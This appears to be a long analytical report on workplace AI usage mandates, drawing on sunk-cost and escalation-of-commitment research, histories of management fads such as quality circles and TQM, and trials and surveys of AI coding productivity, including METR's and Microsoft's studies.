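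A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. Suppose a company has paid $2 million for AI licenses that it cannot return. Using the tool for another year would cost $500,000 in training and support and bring in $400,000. The company should stop, because continuing would lose another $100,000 and the $2 million is gone either way. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue anyway because of what one has already spent.

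*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested whether people who paid more for theater tickets would use more of them. At a university theater, the seller randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone had the same right to attend and nobody could get the money back, so the price should have made no difference. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The groups were also small, with 17 to 19 people each, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

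Arkes and Blumer found a much larger difference with a questionnaire about an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect. A competitor has just started selling a faster, cheaper one. When the company's $10 million project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the rest of the money to finish it. When the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 would spend its last $1 million on the idea. The result was the same when they raised the cost of starting to $10 million.

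This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sunk costs, because finishing a plane is a different purchase from starting one. If a second-best plane were worth $3 million, the company should spend $1 million to finish it but not $10 million to build it from nothing. The theater experiment avoids this problem because all the ticket holders faced the same choice.

People can also refuse a good investment because it would make an earlier one look wasteful. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, a printing company spends $200,000 on new equipment, and a week later a bankrupt competitor offers it an excellent printing press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students accepted the offer. When it had gone on a press, only 43 of 81 did, although the cheap press would improve on the company's current one by the same proportion in both cases. Arkes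 later ran three studies of people's aversion to waste, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports successful replications of two of them.

### Causes beyond the individual

Staw and his co-author Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and organizational. Project causes are features of the project, such as a long wait for the benefits or a high cost of closing it down. Psychological causes include self-justification and overoptimism. In the airline scenario, for example, students put the finished plane's chance of financial success at 41% if the company had already invested and 34% if it had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

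Decision makers may also persist for social reasons, because observers may reward persistence. In experiments with 2,754 US adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A manager may therefore continue a failing project to protect their reputation, even if they understand sunk costs. This differs from reputational herding because the manager is trying to look consistent with an earlier decision rather than with other managers.

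Organizational causes of persistence include the jobs, budgets and political alliances that form around a project. Arkes and Blumer quote two US senators who argued in 1981 that stopping the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway would waste the $1.1 billion already invested, though they acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives. Some people create sunk costs deliberately. A nuclear industry executive quoted in the same article wanted to get many plants under construction before opponents noticed, expecting that nobody would then stop them. An executive who wants AI use to become permanent could similarly buy licenses and reorganize teams before anyone evaluates the tool.

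A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues drew on more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money or time on a project are more likely to continue it. But many studies in this field use hypothetical scenarios, and people's tendency to continue varies a great deal from one scenario to another.

### Software projects and the deaf effect

Software projects resemble AI rollouts more than theater tickets do. In 2000, Mark Keil and colleagues estimated from a survey of information systems auditors that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree, meaning that organizations keep committing resources to them despite signs of failure. Auditors may remember troubled projects best, so the true share could be lower. Of the explanations the researchers compared, the wish to finish a nearly complete project best distinguished projects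 that escalated from those that did not.

Most AI mandates have no natural end, so the wish to finish should matter less for them. It could still matter when the goal is for everyone to use AI. A company where 97% of staff use AI may press the last 3% harder than it pressed anyone else, even though the tool may suit their work least.

Keil and his co-authors also studied the deaf effect, in which decision makers receive bad news about a project and discount it. This is a different problem from subordinates withholding the news. In the experiments, decision makers paid more attention to a warning when they found the messenger credible and saw an auditor as a partner rather than an opponent. A company with a mandate could therefore ignore an accurate report of poor results, particularly one from someone known to dislike AI, even though that dislike might be a reason to check the figures but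 would not make them wrong.

### When persisting is reasonable

Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that many escalation experiments give people ambiguous information and then treat persistence as an error. Armstrong and colleagues agree that Staw's students could not work out the correct answer. A sound decision depends on what the next $20 million would earn in each division, and the students knew only what the divisions had earned in the past. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, participants typically said they wanted to split the money between the divisions because they were uncertain, which is a sensible reason.

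Bad news can reduce a company's confidence in a tool without making withdrawal the right choice. In the earlier rollout example, the tool had a 60% chance of gaining the company $100,000 a month and a 40% chance of losing it $80,000. The company should continue as long as the chance that the tool helps is above about 44%. Suppose a tool that helps has a disappointing first quarter half the time, while one that harms has a disappointing first quarter 80% of the time. One disappointing quarter lowers the chance that the tool helps to 48%, so the company should continue. If the next quarter is just as informative and also disappoints, the chance falls to 37% and the company should stop. An onlooker who expected it to stop after the first quarter would mistake the decision to continue for escalation.

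Bowen and Radzicki (1991) point out in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that a decision maker also has to consider the costs of ending a project. In the license example, continuing for a year would lose $100,000. If canceling the contract early carried a $200,000 penalty, continuing would be cheaper.

One reply to Bowen is that ambiguity alone cannot explain why students who chose the failing division gave it more money than those who inherited it, since both groups saw the same results. But the groups differed in what they believed at the start. All the students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many who inherited the choice would have preferred the other. Suppose everyone gives 60% to the division they prefer and 40% to the other, regardless of results. Students who chose a division would give it 60%. If half of those who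 inherited the choice disagreed with it, that group would give the division 50% on average. The groups would differ by 10 points even though nobody was trying to justify an earlier decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2009.

A better reply comes from experiments in which one option is plainly worse. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), participants earned a lottery ticket by doing a task and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect. Most did, but 23% kept the worse ticket, which shows that some people persist even when it is clearly a mistake. People tend to value things more once they own them, but this explained only about a third of the effect.

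### Failed and partial replications

Staw's own result has proved hard to repeat. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, and found none. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 participants put 46% of the money back into the failing division, compared with nearly 65% in Staw's experiment.

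Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students in total, using decisions about advertising or product design instead of research spending. On average, participants reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. In five of the seven comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction from Staw's. However, all participants had made the first decision themselves, so the experiments did not test whether responsibility matters.

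Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers tested this in an experiment published in Economics and Business Review (2021). They gave Staw's task, translated into Polish, to another 365 people. Participants invested more in the division that was doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The researchers left out the step in which Staw's students briefly explained their initial decision in writing. They considered it a distraction, but writing down reasons might make people more committed. If so, the effect could be real but depend on having defended the decision, as an executive does in a memo to all staff.

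More recent results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings from a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an earlier experiment with 257 students, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that escalation can occur without them. Together these experiments suggest that responsibility for a failing decision sometimes makes people persist, but less reliably than Staw's original figures imply.

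### Predictions for AI mandates

None of these experiments involved an AI mandate, so they support only predictions about mandates. If self-justification matters, a mandate that a chief executive has defended in public should outlast one with equally bad results that the chief executive has not publicly defended, and a new chief executive should be quicker to withdraw it. The second prediction would lose support if mandates with poor results survived as often under a new chief executive as under the one who issued them.

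Prepaid licenses are likely to create more pressure to use a tool than pay-as-you-go pricing. The theater experiment suggests that this pressure would be greatest soon after the purchase and fade within months. The printing-press result suggests that a company would be slow to switch to a better AI tool if it had just signed a contract for another. Some of this behavior would be sensible, because using a prepaid license costs nothing extra. Requiring staff to use the tool is a mistake only if the benefits don't justify the time it takes them.

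Usage dashboards should make mandates last longer even if managers have no bias at all. A manager who looks only at usage, which almost any mandate raises, never sees a sign of failure. This isn't escalation, which means continuing despite such signs. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people escalated at first but stopped after repeated bad results. A company that measures only usage would never see the bad results that might lead it to drop its mandate. This prediction would be wrong if companies that track sales or faults kept their mandates as long as companies with similar results that track only usage.

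Companies should also be more likely to restate the goals of their mandates after bad results than after good ones. A company that ordered staff to use AI to raise output might later say that the purpose was to build skills or prepare for better tools. Those can be worthwhile goals, and some gains do come late, as they did under one company's mandate to double output. Outsiders can check this prediction only where a company wrote down its original goal.

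### Making it easier to stop

Teaching managers about sunk costs is unlikely to be enough. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, one costing $100 and the other $50, when they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. About a third of economics students chose the $100 trip, roughly the same share as psychology students, even though the economics students had studied sunk costs that semester. Another approach is to try to change how abstractly people think about a decision. In *Construal level theory and escalation of commitment*, Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues used a common exercise for this, but it did not significantly change how abstractly participants thought.

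Changing the conditions of the decision looks more promising. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several methods and found that people committed less to a losing course of action when they had set a minimum target beforehand. Making failure less threatening also reduced commitment, as did judging people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. A company could announce, for example, that its AI mandate will end after nine months unless engineers under it fix at least 5% more faults than similar engineers who are free to choose whether to use AI. If they missed that target, the executive who issued the mandate could withdraw it as planned, without having to admit a mistake.

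The minimum target has to be based on results rather than usage, and the deadline has to allow time for the J-curve. A company can extend the deadline, but it should name the new information that justifies doing so. Otherwise, setting a limit in advance won't protect against escalation.

A company can also ask someone other than the person who issued the mandate to decide whether it continues. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested this advice in a working organization and found conditional support. Research on hiring is consistent with the advice, since supervisors tend to give higher ratings to employees they were responsible for hiring. However, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results when they tested whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation.

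A new decision maker may feel bound by someone else's investment. Białek and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when another person had put time and money into it. An employee who reviews the chief executive's mandate also has a more obvious reason to approve it, since their pay and promotion may depend on the executive. The reviewer should therefore be someone without that dependence, such as an auditor who reports to the board.

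Requiring a comparison group, such as a randomly chosen set of exempt engineers, would reduce the ambiguity that Bowen identified. It can also keep a company from cancelling a mandate that works. If output falls by 5% among engineers under the mandate and by 12% among exempt engineers, the mandate may be helping even though total output is down. The company has to keep the exemption in place until the review, because without exempt engineers for comparison, the same 5% fall could mean either that the tool is failing or that it is preventing a larger loss.

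## Records of earlier management and technology fashions

Archival evidence suggests that a fashion often benefits the chief executive sooner, and more reliably, than it benefits the company. Several researchers have matched press articles about companies with the companies' accounts, reputations and executive pay. These records can show what real managers gain or lose by following a fashion, which experiments with students dividing imaginary money cannot. Most of the evidence comes from large American organizations in the 1980s and 1990s.

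### The rise and fall of quality circles

American companies had some evidence for quality circles when they adopted them. The aerospace company Lockheed started its first circles in 1974 and estimated within two years that 15 of them had saved nearly $3 million, about six times their cost, according to Reference for Business' *Quality Circles*. Other aerospace firms followed, and by 1980 more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had circles or planned to start them. But the estimate was Lockheed's own, and the companies that followed had only this result from another company's factories.

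Managers were eager for a remedy in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when American companies seemed to be losing one market after another to foreign competitors, as Kolesar recalls in *Partial Quality Management*. Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild found in a 1999 study of quality circles that writing about a fashion was emotional and enthusiastic while the fashion grew, and became more reasoned and qualified as it declined. They saw this as superstitious learning, or drawing lessons that experience doesn't support. Managers who relied on the press probably read the careful assessments only after they had decided.

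Many quality circle programs did not last. *Quality Circles in the UK* surveyed 27 companies with early programs in 1981 and again in 1985, when 40% of the programs were clearly still running. Programs tended to survive where senior managers were committed and unions were receptive or at least indifferent. This pattern does not show whether the circles were useful, because committed managers might sustain a good program or a bad one. *Quality Circles After the Fad* (Lawler and Mohrman, 1985) argued that the circles' design often led them to self-destruct. Many companies moved on to total quality management (TQM), an effort to reduce errors across the whole organization that usually also relied on work teams.

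Press attention made fashionable management practices look more widespread than they were. A 1993 government survey of nearly 6,000 US firms, described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Reforming Management*, found that only 42% had adopted any of about half a dozen popular practices. Old press articles are therefore not enough on their own to establish what companies did.

### Who benefited from popular techniques

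In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations. They searched a news database for articles that named a company together with phrases such as "total quality", "work teams" or "employee empowerment". They divided the number of these articles by the company's size to measure exposure, and by all the company's press coverage to measure focus. Focus averaged about 2% in 1994.

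A company can talk about a technique without using it, so Staw and Epstein also needed a record of which companies practiced TQM. George Easton, a former examiner for a national quality award, had interviewed managers at 176 companies that supposedly did. He and a colleague rejected 53 of the companies because their efforts were inadequate. Of Staw and Epstein's 100 companies, 36 were on the final list of serious users. Press exposure and serious use were only moderately correlated, at about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match.

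Staw and Epstein found that neither press attention to a company's use of popular management techniques nor a serious total quality management program predicted a change in its financial performance over three to five years. They measured performance by combining returns on assets, equity and sales. Companies with more press focus on these techniques in 1994 performed worse in 1995, but that comparison did not account for earlier performance, and companies already in trouble may have been the most willing to try something new.

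With only 100 companies, however, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The estimated gain for TQM was 0.16 on a scale where about two-thirds of companies lie within one point of the average. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.5, so a fairly large benefit would fit the data. Easton and Sherry Jarrell had reported a benefit in 1998, when they compared 108 companies that used TQM seriously with estimates of how each would have done without it. Both accounting results and share returns improved.

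Staw and Epstein also acknowledge that company accounts may be a poor measure of a program's effects. A program can reduce faults in one factory without visibly changing the profits of a corporation that has dozens of factories. It can also help a whole industry without giving any one company an advantage. American product quality did improve during the TQM years. AI could likewise make every competitor 10% more productive, and if they all passed the savings on to customers, a comparison of their profits would show no effect.

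The gains in reputation were clearer. Each year Fortune magazine asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate large companies in the industries they know. Between 1991 and 1995, the average rating was 6.7 out of 10, and companies with serious TQM programs gained about 0.35 points more than comparable companies. Press exposure was associated with a further gain, so both using the technique and being known for it seemed to help. Raters thought these companies were more innovative and better managed, but did not rate them significantly higher on financial soundness or use of assets. Financial analysts responded to the fashion much as executives did.

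Staw and Epstein's reputation results come from a statistical test that detects only gains. Under the more usual test, which also allows for losses, two of their three long-term results for press focus would no longer be significant. The results for press exposure and for TQM itself would remain significant.

Chief executives of companies associated with these techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, even though company performance had little or no detectable effect on their pay. Long-term pay such as stock options, which boards usually tie to results, did not rise. The link between press attention and pay remained after Staw and Epstein allowed for company reputation, so rewards for improving that reputation do not fully explain the higher pay. Directors may have taken a fashionable technique as a sign of a capable, up-to-date leader.

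Whether the fashion caused the rewards is harder to establish. Staw and Epstein used press counts from up to five years earlier and allowed for previous pay, so high pay in 1995 can't have produced the coverage. But a persuasive executive might both attract favorable articles and negotiate a large bonus. The sample is another weakness because Staw and Epstein drew it from the largest companies of 1995, which would exclude any company that a technique had already ruined.

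### Early and late adopters

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied total quality management programs in more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored the program to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version. The researchers measured legitimacy partly by the ratings of a national accreditation body.

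According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal and colleagues predicted that hospitals with many partner hospitals already using total quality management (TQM) would tailor it more if they adopted it early, and copy the standard version more closely if they adopted it late. They also predicted that hospitals that conformed more would be less efficient. The summary describes strong support for their framework as a whole.

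These results do not prove that adopting late makes a program less useful. The hospitals that moved first may have had better managers, or more problems that TQM could solve. Hospitals may also gain more from conforming than most businesses do, because they depend on accreditation. Even the efficiency gains remained in some doubt. Nearly a decade later, Alexander (2006) wrote that the effectiveness of hospitals' quality programs "remains to be documented", especially for organizational performance.

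If AI mandates follow the same pattern, companies that start late will more often copy another firm's usage target than work out where AI helps their own staff. A quota of 200 queries a month might impress investors equally at a law firm and a factory, even though the two have very different uses for an AI assistant.

### Fashionable technology and delayed gains

Technology fashions resemble AI more closely than quality circles do. In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) used lists and surveys from 1994 to 2003 to follow 109 large US companies. The study covered eight innovations that were fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and enterprise resource planning (software that connects functions such as accounts, stock and orders). Wang had the companies' budgets for these technologies as well as their press coverage, and could therefore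 separate planned spending from publicity.

| Change | Reputation the next year | Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year | Company performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more articles linking the company with a fashionable technology | Up 0.52% | Up about 0.27% | No difference |
| $1 million more invested in fashionable technology | Up 0.66 points on a 10-point scale | Up about $45,000 | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

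Being mentioned alongside a fashionable technology improved companies' reputations even if they had not invested in it. The $45,000 raise was modest, at about 2% of the $2.2 million average salary and bonus in Staw and Epstein's sample. The effect of investment on reputation cannot stay the same for large budgets, because about $14 million would then move a company from the bottom of the reputation scale to the top. The estimate is therefore better evidence that reputation rose with investment than of how much it rose.

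The investments themselves eventually seemed to pay off, after performance first fell. The J-curve predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Companies with good prospects may have had more money to invest, and would have done well by the third year anyway. The data also covered only companies that stayed large and kept answering the surveys. Even so, most of the eight innovations became an ordinary part of how companies worked after the excitement passed, whereas many companies abandoned quality circles and TQM, having gained little from them.

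Computers took years to show their full benefit. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later examined 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, extra investment in computers raised output by about as much as its cost would suggest. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to the time companies needed to reorganize their work around computers.

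A company that judged its computers after one year would therefore have badly underestimated their benefits. But the long-run gains depended on reorganization, and requiring staff to use computers does not reorganize a company.

### What the earlier fashions imply for AI mandates

Leaders can be rewarded for adopting a fashion before anyone knows whether it works. In Wang's study, reputation and pay rose in the year after an investment, but performance didn't improve until the third year. The chief executives in Staw and Epstein's sample had held their jobs for nearly eight years on average, so many leaders would still be in office to see the results. But a leader who left two years after the investment could gain the pay and reputation whether or not it later improved performance.

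Admiration for an executive's AI mandate is therefore poor evidence that the mandate works. It isn't evidence of failure either, because the investments that won early approval in Wang's study also tended to pay off. These records also don't show that executives follow fashions for the rewards. Staw and Epstein could not tell whether executives had planned on the higher pay and reputation or had only benefited from them.

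The gain in reputation from announcing a mandate may also be temporary. Wang found no such gain from technologies whose press coverage had peaked. As AI becomes an ordinary part of office work, requiring staff to use it should impress outsiders less, even if the tools have become more useful.

Wang, like Staw and Epstein, studied what companies adopted, bought or became known for, not what happens when a company requires each employee to use a tool. Their results are therefore more useful for explaining why executives promote AI than for judging whether a quota helps. Researchers who study AI mandates will have better records of practice, because AI providers automatically log how much each customer uses, whereas Easton had to interview managers to find out which TQM programs were serious. But researchers still can't tell from those logs which queries were useful and which were made only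 to raise usage figures.

The biggest difference between AI and the earlier fashions is how fast the tools improve. Quality circles changed little between 1980 and 1985, so several years of poor results were a good reason to expect more poor results, but last year's result for an AI tool may already be out of date.

The rapid improvement of AI tools also makes it harder to tell whether a late benefit came from starting early. Suppose one company requires staff to use AI in 2025 and sees no benefit until much better tools arrive in 2026, when a competitor first adopts AI. If both companies then produce 15% more than they did without AI, the first gained nothing by starting early. If the first instead produces 20% more because its staff had already learned to reorganize their work, the extra five points are the return on its early start, before subtracting the cost of the unproductive year.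 To measure that return, researchers would need to compare early and late starters using the same version of the tool.

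## Trials and surveys of what AI tools do for productivity

The AI tools that companies began requiring in spring 2025 were much weaker than those their staff use now. It is fair to judge a leader's decision to issue a mandate by the evidence available then, but a decision to keep it today should rest on newer evidence.

### What leaders could know in spring 2025

Several randomized trials had already found that coding assistants saved time on isolated tasks. Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, and those who used GitHub Copilot needed 56% less time. At Google, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 engineers a more complex task, which took about 21% less time with AI. Neither trial was independent of the industry, since Peng's team included employees of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot, and Google also sells AI tools.

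Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. They also review field studies in which developers did their usual work and output rose by 14% to 51%. Those studies measured output in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, all of which can rise when developers write longer code or split up their work. In randomized field experiments by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, less experienced developers gained the most, so the average gain was a poor guide to what senior engineers could expect. Outside programming, Yotzov and colleagues cite studies that found large gains among customer-support agents at a software company and among people doing writing assignments.

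Leaders could also ask their own engineers, who were mostly enthusiastic. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 developers at a technology company in May 2025. They found that 88% thought AI made them more productive, and 44 put the gain at 25% or more. The researchers work for IBM, which sells a coding assistant. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026), of the University of Auckland, questioned the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The engineers consistently believed that AI made them more productive, even as their concentration and mental workload got worse. But Vella and Blincoe accepted only people who were using an assistant at the time, so they missed anyone who had tried one and given up.

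A leader who knew all this in April 2025 had good reason to offer staff an AI tool and to expect some tasks to go faster. But none of these studies tested the effect of requiring staff to use the tool, and there was little evidence on experienced people working in large code bases they knew well.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested that case between February and June 2025 and published the results in July, three months after Shopify's memo. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they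 could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The table gives the forecasts and the result in minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
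| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Because the developers had defined each task before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the trial had only 16 people, so the margin of error ran from 2% to 39% slower. The trial is therefore much better evidence that AI did not speed these developers up than of how much it slowed them down.

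The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

### Why users' reports can mislead a company

A manager who had surveyed these developers would have heard that AI cut their working time by 20%. The measurements showed a 19% increase, so the developers' estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the low end of the margin of error, the estimate was off by 22 points.

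The developers' misjudgment of their speed matters for mandates because asking users is the easiest way to check a tool. In the earlier rollout example, adopting AI immediately was the best policy only if managers stopped when the tool did harm. A company that relied on its engineers' impressions might never find out that it should stop, even if the engineers were honest and the managers wanted to hear bad news. An executive who judges AI by personal experience could make the same mistake. The trial didn't establish why the developers misjudged their speed. Perhaps directing an assistant takes less effort than writing code, so time seems to pass faster.

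The 40-point gap comes from 16 people using early tools, and later surveys have no matching trial to compare with, so it would be wrong to subtract 40 points from every self-reported gain. In one of these surveys, METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, paying about 70% of them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

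AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data in one hour instead of ten. The researcher worked ten times as fast, but if the display was worth only an hour's effort, the project gained nothing. A company that asks staff how much faster AI makes them will therefore tend to overestimate its benefit, even if every answer is accurate.

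The value figures may be too high as well. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

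### Newer tools, and developers who won't work without them

The 2025 slowdown does not apply to current tools. METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

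METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

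Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI cuts the time for 20 of them by three-quarters and the time for the other 80 by 5%, so it saves 19% overall. If the developer keeps those 20 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some sign of such a difference between tasks in METR's data. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected it to speed up substantially.

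The refusals also matter to the case for mandates, because a mandate can change only what staff who are not already enthusiasts do. An average gain among enthusiasts is little evidence of what those staff would gain.

Models have improved a great deal since that trial began. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026, when METR added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that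 the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress has been weaker on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A software engineer can often run automatic tests on an AI tool's output, but someone who writes strategy papers cannot. If the pattern holds at work, a mandate that sets the same usage target for both will suit the engineer much better.

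Evidence from inside the AI companies is more striking but harder to check. Newsroom America reports that, according to a METR study, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's staff also build the tools they use, so other companies might not gain as much.

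### Microsoft's usage records

The largest studies of AI use in software work come from Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its own staff to use them. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), written by three Microsoft employees, followed 16,223 of the company's engineers for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. The study compared each engineer's output in weeks of heavy Copilot use with their output in weeks without it, so differences in skill between engineers could not affect the result. It also adjusted for the hours each engineer spent in coding software and web browsers. An interaction in the table is a suggestion from Copilot, a request to it or an accepted suggestion.

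| Copilot interactions in the week | Change in completed pull requests | Change in those touching seven or more files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | +21% | +11% |
| 42 to 164 | +39% | +47% |
| 165 or more | +41% | +70% |

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations for the increase. If engineers had just split their work into smaller pieces, the increase should have been concentrated in small pull requests, but it was largest in big ones. If a deadline had made a whole team busier, teammates' output should have risen too, but it rose only 1% to 2%. Use of Microsoft's AI in programs such as Word and Outlook, which should not help anyone write code, was not associated with more pull requests.

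Differences between tasks are hard to rule out as the reason Copilot use and pull requests rise together. An engineer might spend one week adding simple features and the next hunting for an obscure fault, with the same number of hours at the keyboard. The first week would probably bring more pull requests and more Copilot use, even if Copilot saved no time. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that only a randomized experiment could settle the matter, but they considered one infeasible because Copilot was already so widely used.

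These figures only weakly support usage targets. Total pull requests were almost the same at moderate and high use, so pushing a moderate user to use Copilot more might achieve little, although large changes did keep increasing. More importantly, these engineers mostly chose when to use Copilot, and presumably used it more when it helped. Someone who must meet a weekly quota may use it on whatever work is left, whether or not it helps.

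Newer tools can carry out several steps on their own from a typed instruction. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two such tools, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. They used the records of engineers who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a margin of error from about 15% to 34%. These engineers already had older AI assistants, so the 24% is the gain over those assistants rather than over working without AI.

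The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the initial gain disappeared by the third month. Four months is too short to tell whether the additional code will be hard to maintain, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure quality or value. The adopters also chose to start early. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no gain when they ran the same analysis on a date three months before the rollout, so the early adopters' output had not already been growing faster than others'.

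Engineers were more likely to try the new tools if their colleagues used them. In teams under the same senior manager, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high when more than a quarter of their peers had recently used it as when none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. Similar people often work together, so colleagues' influence may not explain all of these differences. But if it explains much of them, a company could increase use without a quota by letting engineers see how their peers work with AI.

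### What executives report

Reported company-wide gains are much smaller. A widely repeated claim is that about 90% of executives have seen no productivity gain from AI. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, attributes the claim to a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The figure comes from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, who include researchers at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and several universities. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded their work.

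Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firms over the previous three years. In the revised paper, 89% reported no effect. The abstract of the Atlanta Fed version gives the share as "more than 80 percent". The central banks recruited the executives, checked who they were and mostly did not pay them, so the sample avoids the impostors who can fill paid online polls.

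The 89% may include firms that did not use AI, which were 31% of the total. If it does, and all of those firms reported no effect, then about 84% of the firms that used AI saw none. But many of these firms used AI lightly, and the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?* reports that 60% of these executives expected no further effect on productivity in the near term. The average forecast was a gain of 1.4%, so the other 40% must have expected roughly 3.5% on average. American executives had the highest average forecast, at 2.25%.

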